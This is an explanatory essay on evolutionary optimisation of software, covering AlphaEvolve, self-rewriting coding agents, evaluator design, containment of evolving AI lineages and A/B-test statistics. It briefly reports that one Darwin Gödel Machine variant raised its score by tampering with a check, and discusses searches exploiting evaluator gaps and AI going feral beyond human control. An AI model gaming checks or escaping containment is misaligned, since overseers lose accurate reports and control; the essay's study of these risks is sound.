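# Evolutionary optimisation of software and how it might be contained

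## What does it mean for software to evolve?

Evolutionary optimisation improves something by repeatedly copying, altering and testing it. A computer holds several versions of a program, a text, a web page or an AI agent. It scores each one, replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones, and starts again. Engineers have used this method since the 1960s, on problems as different as designing spacecraft antennas and controlling cranes. In recent years language models have begun to write the alterations. The method doesn't require anyone to know why a good version is good, so it is useful on problems that nobody knows how to solve directly, but the people running it may not understand what it produces.

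The idea of evolution comes from biology, but it can also apply to things that aren't alive. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ from one another (variation), they survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and the offspring of those that reproduce more tend to do so too (heredity). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could work through genes or culture. He also didn't require a struggle over scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth still undergo selection if one divides faster. He concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", and computer programs can have all three.

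### Five versions of a program

Suppose a company wants a faster program for sorting its customer records. It has five versions, called variants, which take 10, 9, 9.5, 12 and 8 seconds on the same test file. The evaluator is the software that runs each variant, checks that the records come out in order and times it. The search keeps the two fastest variants, at 8 and 9 seconds, and deletes the other three. It then makes two altered copies of the 8-second variant and one of the 9-second variant, which take, say, 7.4, 11 and 8.6 seconds. The average of the five has dropped from 9.7 seconds to 8.8, and the best time from 8 to 7.4. One alteration made the program much slower, but this hardly matters because the next round will delete that variant.

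The variation operator is whatever produces the altered copies. Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* describes two kinds in the classical method: mutation, which changes some values of one parent at random, and recombination, which mixes values from two or more parents.

Without variation, the search stops finding improvements. If the operator makes exact copies, the 8-second variant soon fills all five places and the time stays at 8 seconds. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) does not count certain self-reproducing machines as evolving, since all the working replicas they built were identical.

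Heredity is easier to overlook. If an operator ignored the parent and wrote a new sorting program from scratch each time, the new variants would scatter around 9.7 seconds, as the first five did, however good their nominal parents were. The company could still keep the best program it found, but each new program would be a fresh guess, and no gain would build on an earlier one. Lewontin made the same point about the chemistry of the early Earth, where natural selection could not act on molecules that formed without copying from a template.

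Finally, without selection, variants still differ and descend from one another, but the population drifts wherever the alterations push it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured that drift. Each population had twenty agents running the same language model, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose prompts were rewritten copies of a profitable agent's prompt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that had no fines for errors but charged for each token (a word fragment) an agent wrote, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. Nobody told the agents what the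 market rewarded, and they had no memory, so they could not have planned these changes.

The drift appeared in a third condition, which replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, though over ten runs this rise could not be distinguished from chance. The rewriting itself may still have caused it, since a language model asked to rewrite a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate. Because of that possibility, the researchers could attribute the accuracy changes in both markets and the fall in token use to selection, but not the rise in token use in the market that rewarded accuracy.

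### Scores, fitness and descent

In the sorting example, the 8-second variant fills three of the five places in the next population, counting itself and its two offspring. The 9-second variant fills two, and the rest fill none. A variant's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it gets relative to the others, while its time in seconds is only a score. Engineers often use "fitness" for both, and Eiben and Smith introduce it as a notion "based on solution quality". This causes no problems while the evaluator alone decides what gets copied. But if staff start passing the 10-second version around because they like its menus, its fitness rises even though its score stays the same.

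Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin recounts test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group let RNA strands copy themselves with the help of an enzyme. One mutant strand resisted a chemical that slowed copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. A sorting program that outperforms others on one test file may likewise have no advantage on another.

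The company wants its staff to wait less on an ordinary working day. The time on the test file is a proxy for this, a measurable score used in place of what the designer wants, and nearly every evaluator relies on one.

An archive is a set of earlier variants that the search keeps as possible new parents. The company might archive its 9.5-second version because that version sorts by an unusual method, which could lead to a faster version after a few more changes. A lineage is a variant together with all its descendants. In the token-charging market of Pilgrim and colleagues, an average of 1.3 of the twenty founding lineages survived to the last round, and in eight runs out of ten every remaining agent descended from a single founder. Under random replacement, an average of 6.7 lineages survived. Strong selection quickly removes alternatives from a population, which is one reason to keep an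 archive.

### Training, design and directed changes

Most of what people call "training" in AI works differently. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, and a formula measures its error. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight, that is, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

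new weights = old weights − (step size × slope of the error)

Repeating this many times is called gradient descent, and it requires a slope. The text of a sorting program has no slope with respect to running time, because a line can't be slightly deleted. Evolutionary search only requires knowing which variants scored better. Eiben and Smith therefore find it competitive when the score changes abruptly, is noisy or has many separate peaks. However, it requires a lot of testing. In one comparison they report, conventional mathematical methods did better when few evaluations were allowed, and evolutionary methods did better when more were allowed. Neither kind of search guarantees the best possible answer on a hard problem.

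Deliberate design also differs in that an engineer who writes a fast sorting program can normally explain what each part is for. An evolved program may contain parts that nobody chose for a reason and that survived because the variants containing them scored well. NASA flew an evolved antenna on its ST5 spacecraft. According to Eiben and Smith, the search that produced it often generated shapes that expert designers would have been unlikely to produce. Eiben and colleagues use the term "second order engineering" for building the system that builds the product, which gives people a weaker influence on the product itself.

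Language models blur this contrast. A random edit to a program usually breaks it, but a language model can read the program, notice that it sorts the same list twice, and propose sorting it once. Such changes are directed, in the sense that they are meant as improvements before any test is run. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* lists this among the reasons why AI could evolve faster than organisms do, since it need not wait for useful mutations to arise by chance. Directed changes can still be wrong, and they can also be biased, as the possible lean towards elaborate prompts suggests.

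*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the work a directed operator can do. The method improves a coding agent by rewriting its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the language model. The model reads the scaffold, identifies concrete weaknesses, writes several separate fixes and combines the compatible ones into a single descendant. No fix or descendant attempts a benchmark task during this process. On 60 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the share the agent solved rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two rival methods that selected by task scores reached 86.7% and 88.3%. The method still involved some selection, because automatic checks discarded versions that failed to run properly, and performance collapsed without those checks. The result comes from one set of tasks, but it suggests that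 a search with a capable operator can make large gains even with a crude evaluator.

In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to run "numerical organisms", numbers that copied themselves through its memory under simple rules and interfered with each other. He set them no task, and the patterns that copied themselves well were the ones that remained. Most later work did set tasks. Several groups developed their own evolutionary methods in the 1960s and 1970s, including John Holland's genetic algorithms, which encode each candidate solution as a string and breed the strings by mutation and recombination. Genetic programming applied the approach to programs, and the separate branches merged in the 1990s into what is now evolutionary computation. In the early 2020s Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model to change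 programs, in place of random operators with no foresight, and later systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve built on the same idea.

### Where variants act, and who decides what is copied

The sorting search can run on one machine. It is a closed search, meaning that its variants run only inside a test environment and affect nothing else until a person releases one. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a real example that is evolutionary in a loose sense. A coding agent spent fifteen sessions of up to half an hour each improving programs for tasks such as packing circles into a square. Each session began from the code that the previous one had saved, and the final output was a file. A separate scorer tested the results on problems kept outside the agent's workspace.

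A world-acting system is one whose variants affect people, networks, markets or physical things during scoring or use. An example is an online shop that shows different versions of its front page to different visitors and keeps whichever sells most. Real people read the variants and spend money while the search is still scoring them. Eiben and Smith expected more such systems, with a "design-deploy-adapt loop" in place of a design finished before anyone uses it. A search does not belong to this class just because its output is physical. Eiben and colleagues point out that robot evolution has mostly taken place in simulation, and that when a team did build the winning robot, the evolution was already over.

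Evolving software also differs in who decides what gets copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans impose the selection criterion and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The shop is a breeder, like a farmer who keeps the seed of the best plants. It chose sales as the criterion and can stop copying pages at any time. A computer worm that made small errors when copying itself would be an ecosystem case. The copies that antivirus software missed would keep spreading and the rest would die out, without anyone choosing which survived. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, matches the two scenarios to domestication and going feral, though he and Müller's group disagree about how close AI is to the feral one.

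Whether software has a breeder is separate from whether it acts on the world. The shop's search acts on the world with a breeder in charge, while Barricelli's numbers had no breeder choosing among them and had no effect outside the computer. Some cases fall between having a breeder and not having one. Pilgrim and colleagues let bankruptcy remove agents and did not rank them by a stated goal, but they wrote the market's rules themselves and acknowledge that their design resembles an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with an economic score.

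### Three things "containing" can mean

One way to contain an evolutionary process is to limit how hard it optimises. The company could stop its search after ten rounds, or accept the first version that runs in under 7.5 seconds. A shorter search is less likely to find variants that score well by exploiting oddities in the evaluator without being useful. However, it doesn't prevent harm early in the search, such as a variant wiping the disk in the first round.

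For that, the company needs to limit what variants can access. It can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what code can read, write or contact. A sandbox protects everything outside it during the search, but it does not improve the evaluator, and a person may still install a defective winner elsewhere. The sandbox must also enforce its limits. Liang and colleagues told their agent in writing to keep its work inside the workspace, but such an instruction works only as long as the agent follows it.

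The remaining option is to limit what gets copied. Eiben and colleagues propose that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where people can count them, test the new ones and stop production. For AI agents, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want signed variants that their makers can revoke, along with records of descent, and want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" Copying should have its own controls because mistakes accumulate through it. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that an accepted update can persist and shape later modifications. However, controlling copying does little about the harm a single variant can do before anyone copies it.

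Which of these limits are available depends on the setting. A breeder running a closed search can apply all three, and already has the last one as long as people approve each release. In an ecosystem, nobody runs the search, so nobody can stop it after ten rounds. The remaining options are to restrict what the variants can reach and whether they can copy themselves.

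## How does evolutionary search improve a program?

An evolutionary search can improve a program only if its variation operator produces working code often enough to provide candidates for selection. For most of the field's history, producing working code that often was the main difficulty.

### Random edits

John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* popularised the evolution of whole programs. Koza represented each program as a tree. The formula (a + b) × 2, for example, has the multiplication at the top and the addition on a branch below it. Mutation replaced a branch with a randomly generated one, and recombination swapped branches between two parents. Koza chose operations that could all accept one another's outputs so that the offspring would run. This worked for formulas and short programs, but the parts of ordinary software can't be combined as freely.

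Genetic improvement, which grew out of this work in the 2000s, starts from human-written software. Its operators typically delete, copy or swap existing lines, and the program's own tests check whether it still works. Researchers used it to repair bugs and speed up programs. Reusing lines helps because a line written for a program is more likely to make sense elsewhere in it than a random string of symbols.

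Even so, random edits tend to break code, because the lines of a program depend on one another. In the sorting example, if an edit deletes the line that opens the customer file, every later line that reads from the file fails. Useful changes also often have several parts. Switching to a faster sorting method means adding the new method and then calling it. A variant with only the first part runs no faster than its parent, so it has no advantage in selection, and the second part may never follow. A language model can write both parts in one edit.

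### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve places such edits inside an evolutionary loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the language model as AlphaEvolve's source of variation, while the user normally supplies the evaluator.

The user begins with a seed program and marks the regions that the search may change, and the rest stays fixed. In the sorting example, the company could mark the sorting function and leave the code that opens the customer file unmarked. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes the evaluator as a script that compiles, tests and scores each candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The user can also attach background documents. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends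 keeping them under 200,000 tokens, because longer material makes the edits worse.

The seed goes into the archive, and the system picks a parent. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques that keep the archive varied despite strong selection. An island model keeps several populations separate and occasionally moves good programs between them. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each group, so a long program only has to beat other long programs.

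In *CodeEvolve*, Borra, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system they built at the software company Salesforce. It has five islands arranged in a ring. Every 50 generations, the top 10% of each island's programs move to the two neighbouring islands. The system draws a parent from an archive of the best programs with probability 0.7, from the current island with probability 0.2, and otherwise uniformly at random from all programs.

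Next, the system assembles a prompt for the language model. Salesforce's prompt contains the parent program, measurements of where it spends its time, some of the best variants so far, and error messages from earlier failures. AlphaEvolve's users can choose whether the prompt includes only the marked region or also the fixed code around it. Google Cloud recommends including the fixed code for complex changes, although this uses more tokens.

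The language model outputs an edit to the program. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes using two models, the faster Gemini Flash to produce many ideas and the more powerful Gemini Pro to contribute fewer but better ones. The evaluator then compiles the new program and scores it. In the commercial version, the evaluator runs on a machine the customer chooses, and the customer's software sends the scores back to Google. Only correct programs with high scores enter the archive, where they can become parents in turn.

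In pseudocode, the whole loop looks like this:

```
archive = [seed program and its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent   = pick a program from the archive, favouring high scores
    examples = pick a few other strong or unusual programs
    prompt   = task + parent + examples + their scores and errors
    edit     = the language model's reply to the prompt
    child    = parent with the edit applied inside the marked region

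    if child does not compile or gives wrong answers:
        discard child and start the next round

    score = evaluator(child)
    if score is high enough, or child is the best of its kind:
        add child and its score to the archive

return the highest-scoring program in the archive
```

This loop selects programs twice, when they enter the archive and when the system picks a parent. A program can also influence later ones without becoming a parent, because the language model may reuse an idea from an example in its prompt. This serves as recombination, but the model can adapt the reused part to fit the new program, whereas Koza's operators could only insert it unchanged.

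### What AlphaEvolve has found

Some of AlphaEvolve's results are in mathematics, where outsiders can check them. One is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Nobody had beaten Strassen's method for matrices of complex numbers until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. It found this method by evolving a program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication methods, and the changes to that program took 15 mutations.

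Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. Anyone can verify that the spheres don't overlap, regardless of how the arrangement was found.

The results from Google's own operations are harder to check from outside. According to the same announcement, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. Another variant sped up a central calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Since Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's edits, the search helped slightly to produce its own variation operator.

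A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed results from more fields. The system improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising the share of problems for which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. It also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Google regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips.

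Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of the system for Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and it became generally available on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report customers' results with the launch. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines, and FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%. The vendor selected these testimonials and does not report how many customers gained nothing, so the results show that large gains are possible but not how common they are.

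The method doesn't depend on Google's models. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a separate open-source system, also called CodeEvolve, and tested it with several language models on a circle-packing problem. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's reported score of 2.93794. A much smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, fell short at first but reached 2.93957 with a longer run. This is less than 0.1% above AlphaEvolve's score, so the systems perform almost equally on this problem.

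### Agents that rewrite themselves

The program being improved can also be a coding agent, which can then edit its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version of this idea in 2003, the Gödel Machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so in 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

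The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with an archive containing one coding agent. Each round, the system picks an agent from the archive and shows it the record of a task it failed. The agent edits its own scaffold to avoid similar failures, and the edited copy attempts a set of benchmark tasks. Copies that can still edit code enter the archive even if they score below the best agent, because a weak agent may lead to a strong one. The language model's weights never change. Zhang and colleagues reported that the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. In a separate experiment, one variant raised its score by tampering with a check.

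Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that each self-edit in earlier systems relied on a single failure, which is weak evidence of what is wrong with an agent. If an agent fails to fix a bug, its search tool may have missed the right file, or the task may simply have been unusual. The Mendel Gödel Machine therefore uses three kinds of edit:

- Clonal mutation is the older method, in which the agent sees the record of one failed task.
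- Reaction-norm mutation shows the agent its records on two different tasks, and asks it to find and fix a pattern behind its behaviour on both.
- Cross-lineage hybridisation shows the agent how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, preferably one that succeeded where it failed.

In hybridisation, the failing agent has to work out what the other agent did differently and write its own version instead of copying the code. The comparisons require no extra tests, since the archive already holds the records. To make shared tasks more common, the system gives extra weight to tasks that some earlier agent has failed.

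The choice of parents comes from a predecessor by Wang and colleagues. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution that depends on its s successes and f failures:

draw ~ Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

The system tests the agent with the highest draw, and κ controls how widely the draws vary. With κ = 1, the draws for an agent with eight successes and two failures average 9/12, or 0.75. An untested agent's draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets tested. When the system picks a parent for a new edit, it uses the same formula but counts the successes and failures of the agent's whole lineage, so an agent that scores poorly but has strong descendants can still be picked as a parent.

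Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for comparing failed tasks. Suppose a task relies on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor who knows only that the task failed, and picks a part at random, has a one-in-five chance of choosing the faulty one. If a second failed task relies on only two of those five parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to one in two. If the failures have different causes, comparing them may direct the editor away from the real fault. In the paper's simulations, the researchers choose the benefit of comparison as a setting, so evidence that it occurs in practice has to come from benchmarks.

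On Polyglot, the method raised the score of an agent running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. When Liu and colleagues used the same evolved scaffold with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent scored 96.9%. The edits therefore did more than compensate for one model's quirks. These scores can't be compared directly with the Darwin Gödel Machine's because the two systems started from different language models.

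It is less clear how much of such a gain requires selection by score, since Ren and colleagues nearly matched score-based methods without it.

### How much of the gain comes from evolution?

A final score can't show whether a search produced a new method, adjusted some numbers or reproduced something the language model already knew. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, tried to tell these apart by examining the programs produced throughout 121 runs. The runs used four open-source evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks, six of them mathematical and ten from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

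The researchers sorted the edits into nine types, and a language model then labelled every edit in the collection.

| Type of edit | What changes | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers in the code, but not the method | A slightly different cooling rate in a search procedure |
| Local refinement | A detail within an existing routine | A bonus for boundaries in a scoring rule |
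| Architectural change | The core method | A formula in place of a search through many graph sizes |
| Composition | A new component beside the existing ones | An extra kind of move in a planning search |
| Efficiency | The cost of getting the same result | A partial sort in place of a full one |
| Bug fix | A hidden defect | A check for the failure of a helper function |
| Pruning | A phase or feature disappears | Removal of a final optimisation phase |
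| Refactor | The arrangement of the code, but not its behaviour | A definition moved ahead of its first use |
| External dependency | An imported library | Two optimisation libraries, JAX and Optax |

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for other edits, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 3.58 times for changes to external libraries. The last figure is the least reliable, because it rests on 104 edits and external dependency was the only category that failed the first author's manual check of the model's labels. About two thirds of edits had more than one label, so the study can't show which part of a mixed edit helped. Tuning still had some value, since it was 1.27 times as common among the ancestors of the winning programs as among edits in general.

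In a typical run, the best program was only six edits away from the seed on mathematical tasks and four on contest tasks. Most of the other programs in a run were not ancestors of the best one, though some may have helped as examples in prompts.

About 30% of the lines added during the runs had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. In one run the cooling rate went from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, then repeated the cycle. The main text describes the restored lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix the 30% also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers, so the share of exact copies must be lower. Still, the repetition grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the language models had little information about what had already been tried in their lineage.

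#### Replaying the breakthroughs

Repeating the step that produced a breakthrough can test whether it depended on a rare lucky edit. If it did, the repeats should usually fail. Pelleriti and colleagues picked 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program, and gave a language model each original prompt ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original. In the median case, they reached 76% of its score.

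The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible even though the particular programs are not. But the 76% figure is a share of the original score, not of the gain. If a parent scores 90 and its breakthrough child scores 100, a replay that scores 76 is worse than the parent. In one case they describe, the replays reached 96% of the original score by reverting to the parent program. The replays show that a prompt containing a good parent usually leads to another working program, but they are weaker evidence that it leads to another improvement.

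#### Tuning the constants of one program

The most direct test of evolution's contribution compared it with a much simpler procedure. Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as p = s(θ), where s is its structure and θ is the set of numbers in it that someone could adjust. A sorting program might switch to a simpler method for lists of fewer than 16 items. The switch belongs to s and the number 16 to θ. They then define a tuning gap:

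tuning gap = best score of the evolutionary run − best score from adjusting θ in one program

If the gap is large, evolution found a better structure. If it is zero or negative, adjusting the numbers in a single program would have done as well.

They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model to choose up to eight adjustable numbers in each. They then tuned these numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier tests to predict which settings are likely to score well and tries those next. Each program got 24 tests. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and lowered the scores of 6. For 15 programs, they also report how tuning compared with the final result of the whole run, and it matched or beat that result in 13. In one geometry problem, 100 iterations of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a single program from the same run reached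 0.886.

This is strong evidence that the later part of these runs was mostly an inefficient way of adjusting numbers. Evolution as a whole may still have been necessary, because the tuned programs came from earlier iterations and already contained whatever structure those had found. To measure what the earlier iterations contributed, researchers would need to tune the original seed programs in the same way. The comparison also covers only 15 programs, all for mathematical tasks. Contest programs may differ, and a search that improves a scaffold often changes instructions and tools, which have few numbers to tune.

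Alternatively, the good ideas may come from the language model alone, with no need for selection. Pelleriti and colleagues cite a paper by Gideoni, Risi and Gal, which found that simple baselines could match elaborate evolutionary systems. Salesforce's experience suggests that whether selection is needed depends on the problem.

### Seven functions at Salesforce

Borra and colleagues used their version of CodeEvolve on a large Java program that Salesforce runs in production. Their system first measured which functions took the most time, and the researchers selected seven of them. Each candidate had to compile and pass the existing tests before later checks of its speed and code quality. The researchers measured speed by replaying real customer traffic in a sandbox. A language model also reviewed each candidate, but its review had a weight of only 0.1.

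The seven functions ran 15.22 times faster on average, but most of this came from one function that ran 90.34 times faster. The median speedup was 1.85 times, and the other six functions averaged 2.7 times. These figures are for individual functions, not the whole program. If a function takes up 1% of the program's running time, making it 90 times faster reduces the total by slightly less than 1%.

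The function with the largest gain compared two lists by searching one of them for every item in the other. With 1,000 items in each list, that can take a million comparisons. The evolved version put the smaller list into a hash set, a structure that can look up an item in roughly one step, so the same job takes about 2,000 steps. Any experienced programmer knows this technique, but the search was valuable because it applied it reliably to code that people had left slow.

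Borra and colleagues compared evolutionary search with a single request to a language model. The single request gave an average speedup of 7.12 times and did slightly better than evolution on two functions where the best change was a standard substitution. Evolution did better on the other five. On one of these, the single request slowed the code to 0.85 times its original speed, while evolution reached 1.85 times. But the single requests went to Claude 4 Sonnet, while the evolutionary results are averages over four other models, and evolution made many attempts instead of one. A fairer comparison would make the same number of independent requests and keep the best result. This would show how much of the improvement comes from building on earlier variants and how much from making more attempts.

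A second experiment, on programs in Salesforce's language Apex, measured what the checks and repairs contribute. In 20 iterations, a basic version of the search produced an average of 7.9 programs that passed all tests. The full version, which gives the model richer context and repairs failed candidates, produced 19.5. The best score in a run rose only slightly, from 0.9415 to 0.9495. The additions made the search much more dependable, but the basic version could already find a good program.

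### What the evaluator has to do

All of these searches need an evaluator that is fast, automatic and trustworthy. Speed matters because a search tests so many candidates. Klarna's run tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. At one test a day, the same search would have taken sixteen years. People can't judge that many candidates one by one, so a script has to, which restricts the method to problems where a script can measure success.

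The need for trust is the hardest to meet. InfoQ's (2026) report on AlphaEvolve's release notes that the search will exploit whatever the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is wrong in ways the tests don't catch. It also quotes a practitioner who attributes most of the published successes to carefully designed test environments, even though the language models get the attention.

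Designing that environment can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The retailer Coolblue, which used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand, needed accurate forecasts for both the next seven days and the next 28. Its evaluator combined the two periods and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, because a variant could otherwise have scored well while leaving the shop without stock.

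Some users keep a person at the end of the process. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, leaves the benchmark, the review and the decision to release to its engineers. Borra and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks only partly test whether two programs behave the same, and suggest adding human review.

Hidden tests can help measure how far an evaluator can be trusted. Pelleriti and colleagues used programming contests in which the searches received scores on public tests, while the organisers judged entries on private ones. They then rescored the evolved programs on the private tests. For two of the four systems, the private score fell while the public score rose on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, the winning programs from the systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating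 points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

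## How is content selected by people's responses?

Publishers, shops and advertisers use a crowd as the evaluator, with people's clicks, purchases or likes as the score. They do this because a script can time a sorting program but can't determine which headline people will click on. A crowd's scores are slower and noisier than a script's, so this kind of search can easily select content that scored well by luck.

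### A/B tests and the number of readers

In an A/B test, a news site shows each visitor one of two headlines for an article, chosen at random. After a while, it shows the more popular headline to everyone. The random assignment makes the two groups of visitors similar on average, so a large difference in clicks probably comes from the headlines.

The website Upworthy ran 32,487 such tests between January 2013 and April 2015. *TEA-Time* (2026) reports that a caching error affected roughly 22% of them, serving one version at a time instead of choosing at random for each visitor. If one headline runs in the morning and the other in the evening, a difference in clicks may only reflect who visits the site at those hours.

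A properly random test still needs many readers. Suppose the current headline has a true click rate of 5.0% and a new one has 5.5%. The site chooses a significance level of 5%, so it will wrongly report a difference in 5% of tests between equally good headlines. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The standard formula for the number of readers per version is:

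n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.055, this gives:

n = 7.85 × 0.0995 / 0.000025 ≈ 31,000

The whole test therefore takes about 62,000 readers. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of readers needed. Telling 5.0% from 5.25% takes about 122,000 readers per version, and telling 5.0% from 7.5% takes about 1,500.

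Upworthy's tests were too small to reliably detect modest improvements. *LOLA* (2024) reports 538 million displays and 8.2 million clicks across the tests, a click rate of 1.5%, and notes that Upworthy didn't calculate in advance how much traffic a test required. Each version got about 3,600 displays on average. At that click rate, a test of this size can reliably detect only improvements of about 60% or more. Detecting a 10% improvement would take about 107,000 displays per version.

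### Many variants, too few readers

Luck matters more as the number of versions grows. Suppose an editor tries 20 headlines on 2,000 readers each, and every headline has a true click rate of exactly 5.0%. Each measured rate has a typical error of 0.49 percentage points. The highest of 20 measurements is on average 1.87 typical errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring headline will appear to have a click rate of about 5.9%, which is 18% too high.

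Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the measured gain of the best candidate overstates its true gain. If the test uses fresh data, the average overstatement is:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.87 for 20). The term h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Animal breeders call this quantity heritability and use it to predict how much of their best animals' advantage will appear in the offspring.

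If the 20 headlines do differ, with true rates spread around 5.0% by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest-scoring headline will measure about 6.1% with 2,000 readers each, but its true rate will average only 5.3%. With 31,000 readers each, the highest-scoring headline will measure 5.6% and have a true rate of 5.5%. The larger test gives a more accurate estimate and picks a better headline, but it needs 620,000 readers in total.

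Noise can also cause a site to adopt a worse version. If a new headline is half a point worse than the current one and the typical error is half a point, it will still appear better 16% of the time, by about a quarter of a point on average. A site that adopts every apparent winner may therefore record a series of gains while its actual click rate falls. Testing each winner again on new readers removes this bias but requires more traffic.

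### Shifting readers during the test

An A/B test sends half its readers to the worse headline until the test ends. A multi-armed bandit algorithm instead shifts readers towards the leading headline during the test. The name refers to a gambler choosing which arms of a slot machine to pull without knowing which pays best. *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) describes two common ways of choosing which version to show.

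Thompson sampling uses the same kind of random draw that the Mendel Gödel Machine uses to pick agents to test. To choose a headline for each visitor, the program draws a number for every headline from Beta(clicks + 1, displays without a click + 1) and shows the one with the highest draw. If one headline has 10 clicks from 200 displays and another has 16 from 200, the second gets the higher draw nearly nine times in ten. The first is still shown to some readers, so it can recover if its poor start was bad luck.

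The upper confidence bound method has no random draws. It adds a bonus to each headline's measured click rate and shows the one with the highest total:

measured rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of displays so far and n is how many of them showed this headline. A headline with few displays has a large bonus, so the program keeps returning to it until the evidence against it is strong.

*A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared Thompson sampling with the usual method on Yahoo's front page, which was to split traffic equally between headlines and then switch to the winner. Thompson sampling got 3.69% more clicks, although the comparison used past click data and simulated responses instead of a live experiment.

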